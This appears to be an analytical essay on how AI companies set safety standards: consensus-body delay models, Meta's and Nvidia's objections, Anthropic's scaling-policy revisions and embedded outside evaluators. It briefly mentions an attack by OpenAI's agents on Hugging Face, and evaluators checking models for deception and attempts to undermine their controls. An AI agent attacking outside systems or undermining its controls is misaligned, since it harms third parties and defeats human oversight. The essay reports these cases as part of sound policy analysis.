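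Industry standards may also fit open models poorly. In July 2026 Huang shared a letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, defending models that anyone can download, according to Fortune (2026). Meta signed it too, and Calcalist quotes its warning against "premature restrictions on open models". A standard written for closed models might require developers to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once thousands of people have copies. Developers of open models therefore have reason not to join such a standard. But a model that can't be recalled also needs more careful testing before its release, which is a stronger reason to write a different standard for open models than to have none.

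Huang has also said in an interview that some companies want regulations "to their advantage" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). Nvidia has an interest too, because it supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and could receive fewer chip orders if the race slowed.

### Meta and the EU code

Meta had already refused to sign one set of common rules, the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's AI Act and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed to signing the code, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

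Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also argued the code would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. In support, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to TipRanks.

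The Commission answered that signing would bring more legal certainty, while companies that stayed out could expect more inspections. Both sides could be right, because a code gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law, but if the code requires more than the law does, a signatory takes on duties it could have avoided. Kaplan objected to a code that also covered copyright, so his objections are weak evidence of whether Meta would have accepted the safety rules alone.

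Refusing the code did not exempt Meta from the Act. Developers of the most advanced models must still deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). For the first year, the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so, so staying out of the code carried fairly little financial risk. Since August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with $200 billion in yearly sales, 3 percent is $6 billion. If such a company stays out of the code, it has to be confident that its own way of complying will satisfy the inspectors.

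### Who would control the standard

Zuckerberg and Huang also objected to who would run a common body. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that in the weeks before mid-September 2026 they and Elon Musk separately raised concerns with President Trump about Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded watchdog. They feared it would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had earlier praised the plan in public. Zuckerberg may not have opposed it outright. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an August phone call he did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach.

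None of these objectors leads the market for AI models. Nvidia leads in chips, and the proposed rules would fall mainly on its customers. Meta has been trying to catch up, and *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026) covers what went wrong with its Llama 4 model. The companies that lead in models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are asking for a common standard. Research on compatibility would predict the opposite, but this fits the example of two unequal companies, in which the follower had nothing to gain from a standard. It also fits the suspicion that leaders want to raise their rivals' costs. A leader in AI models that waited would give up more influence over the rules than Meta did, because rivals could not easily write a credible standard without it.

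The objectors' success may have left them worse off. 李 reports that after the government's plan stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. The three went ahead with SAFA, and some people in the industry now worry that developers of open models will struggle to take part in writing its rules. SAFA's planners do not expect to evaluate Meta's models in the first round, but its standards could apply to them later if they become capable enough. By then, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose influence Zuckerberg and Huang feared, would have written the tests.

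## How delay pays inside a consensus body

A company can also wait from inside a standards body. Most of these bodies decide by consensus, so a member that keeps objecting can delay the text while still having a say in it. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, mention Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology. Economists have studied this kind of delay mostly in compatibility standards, which make products work together, but much of the reasoning also applies to safety standards.

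### Two companies, two tests

Suppose a leader and a follower both make warehouse robots and agree that the industry needs a safety certificate. Each wants the certificate to use the test that suits its own design. Both would be better off with either test than with none, but each would gain $10 million more from its own test than from its rival's, because the company whose test is rejected has to redesign its robots. They cannot compromise on the test or pay each other to give way.

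Each month without a certificate costs the leader $0.5 million and the follower $1 million. The leader already sells its robots at a profit and loses only its most cautious customers. The follower is new, and few buyers will take its robots uncertified.

This is a war of attrition. Every month each company either holds out or concedes, and the dispute ends when one of them accepts the other's test. Let *c* be what another month costs a company, *S* what it gains if its rival gives way, and *λ* the chance that the rival gives way that month. The company is indifferent between waiting and conceding when

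*λ* × *S* = *c*, or *λ* = *c* ÷ *S*.

The company should hold out if its rival is more likely than that to give way; otherwise, it should concede now and save the money.

When the companies know each other's costs, there is an equilibrium in which either might concede at any time. Each concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. The follower concedes at a rate of 5 percent a month (0.5 ÷ 10) and the leader at 10 percent (1 ÷ 10), so agreement takes a little under seven months on average. Neither company does better on average than if it had conceded on the first day, because the expected cost of delay cancels the expected gain from waiting.

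The leader gives way more often here, even though it loses less by waiting. The same losses from delay also allow a simpler outcome, in which the leader never concedes and the follower, knowing this, gives in at once. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) suggests this may happen where everyone expects one company to set the standard, as may once have been the case with IBM in computers.

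### Who waits longer

Companies usually know their own costs better than their rivals'. Suppose each knows only that the other's monthly cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $2 million. Companies with high costs give up early, so every month of silence suggests that the rival can afford to wait and is less likely to give in soon. A company holds out until the chance of a concession falls to its own *c* ÷ *S*. If both reason this way, a company with monthly cost *c* gives up after

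*t* = *S* × (1 ÷ *c* − 1 ÷ *C*) months,

where *C* is the highest possible cost, here $2 million. The leader would hold out for 15 months and the follower for five. The follower therefore concedes after five months, having lost $5 million, and the leader gets its test for $2.5 million. The company with the higher cost of delay decides how long the dispute lasts, because it gives up first.

The table changes one number at a time, leaving each company's beliefs about its rival as they were.

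| | Leader would hold out | Follower would hold out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 months | 5 months | Leader's test after 5 months |
| Winning is worth $20 million to each | 30 months | 10 months | Leader's test after 10 months |
| Delay costs the follower only $0.6 million a month | 15 months | 11.7 months | Leader's test after 11.7 months |
| Delay costs the leader $1.5 million a month | 1.7 months | 5 months | Follower's test after 1.7 months |

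The cost of taking part also favors large companies. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium-sized or large corporate user of technology spends about $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such bodies in 2003. A start-up that can send only one engineer to one committee may have to withdraw before the committee reaches agreement.

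So far, both companies have wanted some certificate. But a leader that earns a premium for its safety record may lose that premium if it shares a certificate with the follower. If sharing one would lose the leader $0.8 million a month and having none loses it $0.5 million, each month of delay leaves it $0.3 million better off. The leader will never concede, and if the follower accepts its test, the leader has a reason to find fault with its own proposal. Such a company does better inside the body, where its objections count, than outside, where the others could finish without it.

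Followers also stall. Farrell and Simcoe note in their survey that companies may try to block a standard when a rival is much closer to having a product that meets it, and they cite research on such efforts in Wi-Fi. A leader that joins early with a finished product may give others a reason to delay.

### Committees and markets

A leader tired of waiting can adopt its own test and hope the others follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this approach with negotiation. Companies in its committee model talk before making choices they cannot reverse, while those in its market model do not talk and reach a common standard only if one company commits first and the rest follow. If two companies in the market model commit to different designs at the same time, the industry splits.

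The committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which companies could keep negotiating but also commit on their own, did better still, because the option to act alone improved the committee's performance. The more agreement mattered relative to the conflict over which standard to choose, the more the mixed system behaved like a pure committee.

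This supports staying in the talks while preparing to act alone. However, followers adopt a compatibility standard because their products must work with everyone else's. They have less reason to copy the leader's choice of safety standard, because a warehouse can run two makes of robot that passed different safety tests.

Committees do not always reach agreement. An engineering committee on ultra-wideband wireless networking disbanded after three years because two camps, each with its own consortium, could not agree on a design.

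### Whether waiting selects better proposals

Delay may bring some benefit by helping a consensus body choose the better proposal. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, each of two companies knows how good its own proposal is but cannot prove it to the other. A company that concedes gets a share of the value of its rival's proposal, however good its own was. The winner gets a larger share of the value of its own proposal, so a company with a good proposal has more to gain from holding out. The company with the weaker proposal therefore gives up first, and the better proposal wins.

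How long this takes depends on what they call vested interest,

*v* = (*W* − *L*) ÷ *L*,

where *W* is the winner's share of the standard's value and *L* the loser's. If the two shares are nearly equal, the better proposal wins almost at once. As the gap grows, even companies with mediocre proposals hold out.

Farrell and Simcoe compare this process with tossing a coin on the first day, and with letting the companies argue for a while before a neutral party tosses the coin. The table applies their formulas to a case where a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. It shows what the companies would get under each process, as a percentage of what they would get if the better proposal were chosen immediately.

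| | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss on the first day | 75 | 75 |
| Waiting until one side concedes | 80 | 61 |
| Coin toss by a neutral party at the best moment | 86 | 80 |

When companies have a moderate vested interest in their own proposals, waiting for rivals to drop out works better than tossing a coin on the first day. When their vested interest is strong, the immediate toss is better. A neutral party improves on both by tossing the coin later, even if it knows nothing about the proposals, because the companies with the weakest ones have dropped out by then. If the companies discount the future at 10 percent a year, the best time for the toss is after about 14 months when vested interest is moderate and seven months when it is strong. Companies with weak proposals don't wait for the toss because a rival that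 is still holding out probably has a better proposal, and they would rather share in its benefits than win with their own.

The result depends on patience being a sign of quality. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other things affect how long a company can wait, and that large companies may win because they need a standard less. The robot maker in the earlier example won because it could wait, regardless of which test was safer.

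### Evidence from internet standards

Real delays can be much longer than those in the robot example. In 1991 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical equipment, took an average of 87 months to develop a standard. That figure does not separate time spent on engineering from time spent on rivalry.

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose committees write many of the standards that computers use to communicate online. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but the share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001. Over the same period, the time needed to agree on a standard roughly doubled, from 490 days for proposals submitted in 1993 to about 1,000 for those submitted in 2001.

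Simcoe measured commercial conflict with what he called the suit-to-beard ratio. This is the share of email domains on a committee's mailing list that belonged to companies and other .com or .net organisations in the year before a proposal arrived. His full sample included 2,601 proposals submitted to 249 committees between 1993 and 2003.

The committees also publish informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review but receive no endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over these, so they provide a baseline for how long the work takes when the commercial stakes are low. Simcoe compared 773 standards with 393 of these documents and found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The commercial share grew by about 30 points, which implies nearly eight months of delay for a typical standard.

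The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same committee. It rose to 12.3 days, with a much wider margin of error, when he allowed for the possibility that committees moved the most disputed proposals off the standards track. The effect was strongest for standards close to new applications, where companies were inventing products, and weaker for older protocols deep inside the network. Standards with an academic or nonprofit author also took about five months longer, relative to the other documents. He suggests these authors had less to offer in a bargain.

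Email addresses can't identify which participants were stalling. Commercial committees may also have handled harder problems, although the comparison with unendorsed documents removes much of that doubt, as long as the difficulty affected both kinds of document equally. The study cannot show whether the extra time was wasted. Simcoe's model allows for useful delay, because the technology improves while members argue. In earlier drafts he found that slower standards attracted more citations, but that may be because important standards provoke more argument and are also cited more.

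A market leader six months ahead of its nearest rival could keep its whole lead while a committee spent eight months debating a rule that would have reduced that lead.

### How members slow the work

The International Organization for Standardization defines consensus partly as the absence of "sustained opposition" to substantial issues by any important interest. A member that wants delay therefore has to keep objecting, and requesting more study is a convenient way to do so, because evidence on safety is never complete and an engineer with an honest doubt could make the same request. According to a 2004 review of the Internet Engineering Task Force, quoted by Farrell and Simcoe, the organisation had no effective way to deal with one person who was blocking progress and still hear out somebody with a good reason to reopen a decision.

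Members can also narrow a standard's scope. If the robot makers disagree about software updates, the leader can propose a standard that covers only mechanical parts. The committee then finishes quickly and can announce a success, but the harder question of software updates has to go through the process from the beginning.

Voting rules determine how many allies a reluctant member needs to block a proposal. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, lets two-thirds of its members approve a proposal as long as no more than a quarter object. With eight members, three objections are enough to stop it. The International Organization for Standardization lets two-thirds of participating members approve a draft, but expects every effort to resolve negative votes first.

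Withholding data is harder for other members to detect. A committee cannot set a sensible stopping distance for robots without test results, and the leader has usually run the most tests. In their survey, Farrell and Simcoe cite research suggesting that Intel used a similar tactic with USB 2.0, the standard for connecting devices to computers. Intel included a component in the standard but delayed releasing details of how it connected to Intel's chips.

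### Breaking a deadlock

A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. For example, a government agency might promise to accept whatever the industry agrees on by a certain date and to choose for itself after that. Without such a consequence, members can keep negotiating past the deadline. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline can also come too late, because companies that would have conceded shortly before it instead wait to see what the agency chooses. A deadline that comes too early leaves less time for weak proposals to drop out.

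Majority voting removes any single member's veto, but a voluntary body cannot make outvoted members comply, which matters most when the market leader is one of them. The majority may also outvote the only company that has spotted a real danger.

In the model, a neutral chair with a casting vote did well, though the chair sometimes picked the worse proposal. Finding someone neutral is the bigger problem, because most of the experts work for the members. In a US boiler-code case of the 1970s, a committee's own officers helped one manufacturer discredit a competitor's safety device. Hassabis's plan for AI would reduce this problem by eventually having the standards body's own staff write the tests, which would give member companies fewer chances to delay them. But the staff would have to understand the newest models nearly as well as the companies do.

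The threat of a law makes waiting more expensive for everyone. Suppose each month without agreement brings a 5 percent chance of a law that would cost each robot maker $20 million more than conceding would. That adds $1 million to each company's monthly cost of delay. If each knows the other faces the same threat, the follower concedes after about three months instead of five. But a leader that expects the law to hurt its rival more may prefer to wait for it. Lawmakers may also hold back while an industry committee appears to be making progress, in which case a slow committee protects its members from the law. Rivals can also agree to delay, as the US Justice Department accused carmakers of doing with exhaust controls.

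Two other remedies reduce the conflict itself. A committee can start before companies have invested in rival designs, but it may then set the wrong requirement. The designers of the internet's original address format failed to foresee how many addresses the internet would need. A committee can also allow more than one option in the standard. Negotiators broke a deadlock over modems by including both rival protocols. In a safety standard, however, allowing two tests would let every company choose the one it finds easier to pass.

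Meeting more often does little good, according to Farrell and Simcoe, if members are holding out rather than solving technical problems.

### When outsiders pay for the delay

In the war of attrition, the companies that cause the delay also bear its cost, and they stop when it becomes too high. But delay also harms workers, because uncertified robots injure people. If those injuries cost workers $3 million a month, a five-month dispute costs them $15 million, twice what the two companies lose together. The companies would not settle any sooner, because they pay none of that cost. Farrell and Simcoe's calculations of the best time to intervene include only the companies' gains, so a neutral chair who also considered the injuries would have reason to step in earlier.

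The case for letting members hold out until one side gives in is also weaker when a safety test mainly protects bystanders. In the model, better compatibility proposals win because the companies that proposed them profit from their quality. The sponsor of a better safety test earns little from protecting bystanders, so it has no extra reason to hold out. A company with plenty of money and a cheap, weak test could easily outlast that sponsor.

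Agreement on a safety standard also settles less than agreement on a compatibility standard. A company that loses a fight over plugs or modems usually follows the standard anyway, but one that loses a fight over safety can sign the text and then cut corners. Simcoe suggests that with codes of conduct, the struggle may move from drafting to compliance. A member that gives way quickly may not intend to comply.

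The compatibility models leave out one reason for a leader to hurry, which is the risk of an accident while there is no standard. In the earlier example of two unequal companies, an accident cost the leader $60 million and the follower $20 million. If each month without a standard carried a 2 percent chance of such an accident, the leader's monthly cost of delay would rise from $0.5 million to $1.7 million, and the follower's from $1 million to $1.4 million. If neither company changed its view of the other's costs, the leader would now give way first, in less than a month.

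## The case for acting alone first

A leader that adopts a safety standard by itself can start at once, without waiting for a committee, and learn from practice whether the standard works. Getting others to follow is difficult because, unlike with a compatibility standard, rivals don't need to adopt it for their products to work together. People who favour acting alone expect rivals to follow for the sake of hiring, customers and reputation instead.

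### The Race to the Top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls this approach the "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

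The earlier example of a leader and a follower shows how strong this pull has to be. When the leader was careful, the follower earned $6 million a year more by cutting corners than by keeping the standard. If each engineer cost $200,000 to replace, losing 20 a year would cost the follower $4 million, and it would keep cutting corners. Losing 40 would cost it $8 million, so it would do better to adopt the standard. But it might also find a cheaper way to win engineers back, such as publishing a safety policy that looks like the leader's but requires less.

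The leader also earns less while it waits for the follower to take the same care. Compared with both firms cutting corners, the leader in that example earned $8 million a year less when it was careful alone and $4 million a year more when both were careful. It therefore needed two years of shared care to make up for each year the follower held out. Acting alone makes sense for a practice that rivals copy quickly, or for one that costs the leader little until they do.

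Amodei thinks that any company can start a Race to the Top, but that it works better for the leading company, which has more power to push the others to improve. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that stays in front to influence its rivals gives them a reason to build more powerful models sooner. He concedes that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but says it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

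Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that leading in order to set a safety example is not worthwhile if the leader's own safety practices are inadequate, because it draws rivals into a race for capability as well as safety. Mowshowitz adds that a company could set the same example from second place. However, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading company's restraint reduces the danger, so a company that wants to slow the race, and not only improve how companies conduct it, has some reason to be in front.

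Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but sees a flaw. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so a rival may overestimate how much engineers care about them. Amodei's account is also the only evidence that the mechanism works, and his recruits pass on the message partly because he asks them to.

### Scaling policies and who copied them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, offers a better test. It made if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level and introduced the third in May 2025, with filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological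 weapons.

Rivals followed Anthropic, and in less than three years its voluntary practice had become a de facto standard and then part of the law. OpenAI published a similar framework within a few months. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest edition, dates that company's first version to May 2024, which made it the third to adopt one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did, and add that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) also notes that some companies have introduced filters like its own against biological weapons.

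Anthropic's example was only one reason other companies adopted safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, so some later adopters were keeping that promise.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying it when a model is ready to sell. The companies allowed for this by writing in exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its framework, in 2024, also allowed this if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would press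 the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* does not go as far in its passage on this point, but it warns that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

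A leader that cannot be sure of its rivals has good reason to want a clause that lets it lower its standards if a rival does less. But if every company has one, a single careless company can lower everyone's standards. Suppose three companies each promise 100 hours of testing unless a rival does less. If one cuts its testing to 40 hours, the other two may do the same, although both would have done the full 100 if the third had. A condition like OpenAI's might hold one of them at 50 hours, which is more than the rival's 40 but still half of what it promised. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has triggered the clause.

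### Dropping the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause on its own. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by the most capable states, for example, moved to the industry list. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself.

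Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing its promise to pause was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Because it withdrew the promise before having to keep it, nobody knows whether rivals would have paused too or exploited the pause.

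Anthropic gave other reasons in its review. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies didn't establish that the risk was high, because their results were ambiguous and arrived only after more powerful models had appeared. The US government had also become less interested in safety rules. Some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

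Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy, which is that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. A company that sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them will always face this temptation, which grows as the rules get stricter.

Three conditional commitments partly replaced the promise. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly meaning models that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong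 evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The third commitment applies however capable its models are. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than its own and would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than it was for the competitor, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

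For a market leader, this is a more realistic promise than an unconditional pause, because the company can lose no more than the lead it already has. But neither of the two promises to delay applies when two companies are level and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the details. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admitted that people could easily get the impression that the company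 was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They changed their minds because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to be open about that than to keep a promise the company would later abandon. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the new policy, concludes more broadly that a company that can lift its own restrictions will be most tempted to do so when keeping them is expensive. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its own list of versions.

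The loss of trust matters more for the Race to the Top than it would for a law, because engineers and customers reward a company for a safety practice only if they believe the company will keep it up. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, attacked that belief in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

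*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories included safety researchers, advocates of open-source software and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some of them work for companies that build AI, and the list of names is not evidence that Anthropic's models are less safe than anyone else's. "Quietly" is also a poor description of the February change, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons, though the change did weaken the pledge.

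A company known for a promise gets more blame for dropping it than rivals get for never making it. That should make leaders reluctant to break promises, but it may also discourage them from promising much. Investors did not seem to mind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organisation led the statement, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

### Evaluators inside the companies

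By then Anthropic had tried again with a different practice. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for anyone else, while asking governments to require the same of other frontier AI companies. Amodei repeated that request in November in his outline for a federal law.

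Independent evaluators solve part of the problem that weakened the scaling policy, because someone other than the company judges whether it has kept its word. They also let a company prove to its rivals that it is being careful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

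Anthropic could, however, remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. The further ahead a company is, the more of this evidence it will want to hide, so outsiders may be least able to check the company best placed to set an example. Even so, the report raised concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build better AI on its own, and some people responded by calling for new regulation.

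OpenAI followed quickly in words and more slowly in practice. On September 12 Sam Altman, its head, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than the phrase suggests:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
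- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and will choose its own priorities within that run.
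- Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements and help develop common practices, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

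As that answer shows, a weakness of acting alone is that a follower can copy the name of a practice and decide for itself what the name covers, because no committee has defined "employee-like access" or how long a proper evaluation should take. Still, OpenAI had agreements with four outside groups about two months after Altman's promise, and most standards bodies could not have agreed on a definition that quickly.

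It is harder to know how much of this Anthropic caused. Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, but Altman also made it after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, when OpenAI needed to restore confidence. OpenAI presents the November programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House pact signed at the end of September, which also covers outside evaluation. Anthropic's example probably influenced the promise's form and timing, but the pact gave OpenAI a separate reason to carry it out.

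### Volvo's belt and SawStop's brake

Two older inventions show how differently rivals can respond when one company goes first. In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt, a single strap that crosses the lap and the chest. Volvo patented the belt and let every other carmaker use the design for free. In 1967 the belt's designer, Nils Bohlin, published a study of 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. People without belts had died in crashes at all speeds, while nobody wearing one had died in a crash below about 60 miles an hour.

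The design eventually became the normal belt in cars around the world, helped by laws as well as by generosity and good evidence. US rules began to require lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of new cars in 1968, more than eight years after Volvo first fitted them, and initially allowed two separate straps. Many people also did not wear the belts they had. The Australian state of Victoria required drivers and passengers to wear them from 1970. Britain followed for front seats in 1983, and New York became the first US state with such a law in 1984, when only about one American in seven wore a belt.

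SawStop's invention spread much less. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, developed a brake for table saws in 1999. The saw passes a weak electrical signal through its blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade in about five thousandths of a second. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. American emergency rooms treat roughly 30,000 injuries a year from table-saw blades.

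Gass offered the brake to the established manufacturers in return for a royalty. Ryobi nearly made a deal in 2002, and the others declined. Gass and his partners then made their own saws, which went on sale in 2004. They also petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 to require such a brake on every table saw. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. By the end of 2024, more than 21 years after the petition, it had adopted neither.

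Cost is one difference between the two cases. A belt adds little to the price of a car, whereas the commission expected its rule to more than double the price of the cheapest table saws. Manufacturers would have had to redesign their products, pay the royalty and persuade hobbyists to pay more.

SawStop's patents also made it harder for rivals to follow its lead. Volvo earned its money from cars, so it lost little by giving away its seat belt design. SawStop was a new company whose main asset was its saw brake, and it defended its patents. After Bosch announced a saw with its own rapid safety system in 2015, SawStop filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission. Bosch began selling the saw in 2016, and the commission barred its import in 2017.

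This also made a law harder to pass. Regulators could require seat belts without giving Volvo a monopoly, but opponents of the saw rule could argue that it would force everyone to buy from SawStop or pay it. SawStop's earliest patents began to expire in the early 2020s, but a later one was due to last into the 2030s. In 2024 the company offered to give that patent to the public if the rule took effect. If it had made a similar offer in 2003, regulators would have had one less reason to hesitate, but the company might not have survived long enough to make saws.

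Liability may also have discouraged followers. A manufacturer that puts a brake on one saw makes it easier for people injured by its other saws to argue that those saws were defective. SawStop later sued the established companies, alleging that they had agreed among themselves not to license the brake, partly for this reason. They denied it, and SawStop lost because it had sued too late. Refusing the brake also carried a legal risk. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw without one.

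Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and neither Volvo nor SawStop led its market. But price and patents are the differences a leader can influence. An AI company can publish a filter against biological weapons, much as Volvo did with its belt, so that rivals can copy it for little more than the cost of running it. It can't make a pause as easy to copy, because a rival would still have to give up six months to match a six-month delay.

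## The case for binding law

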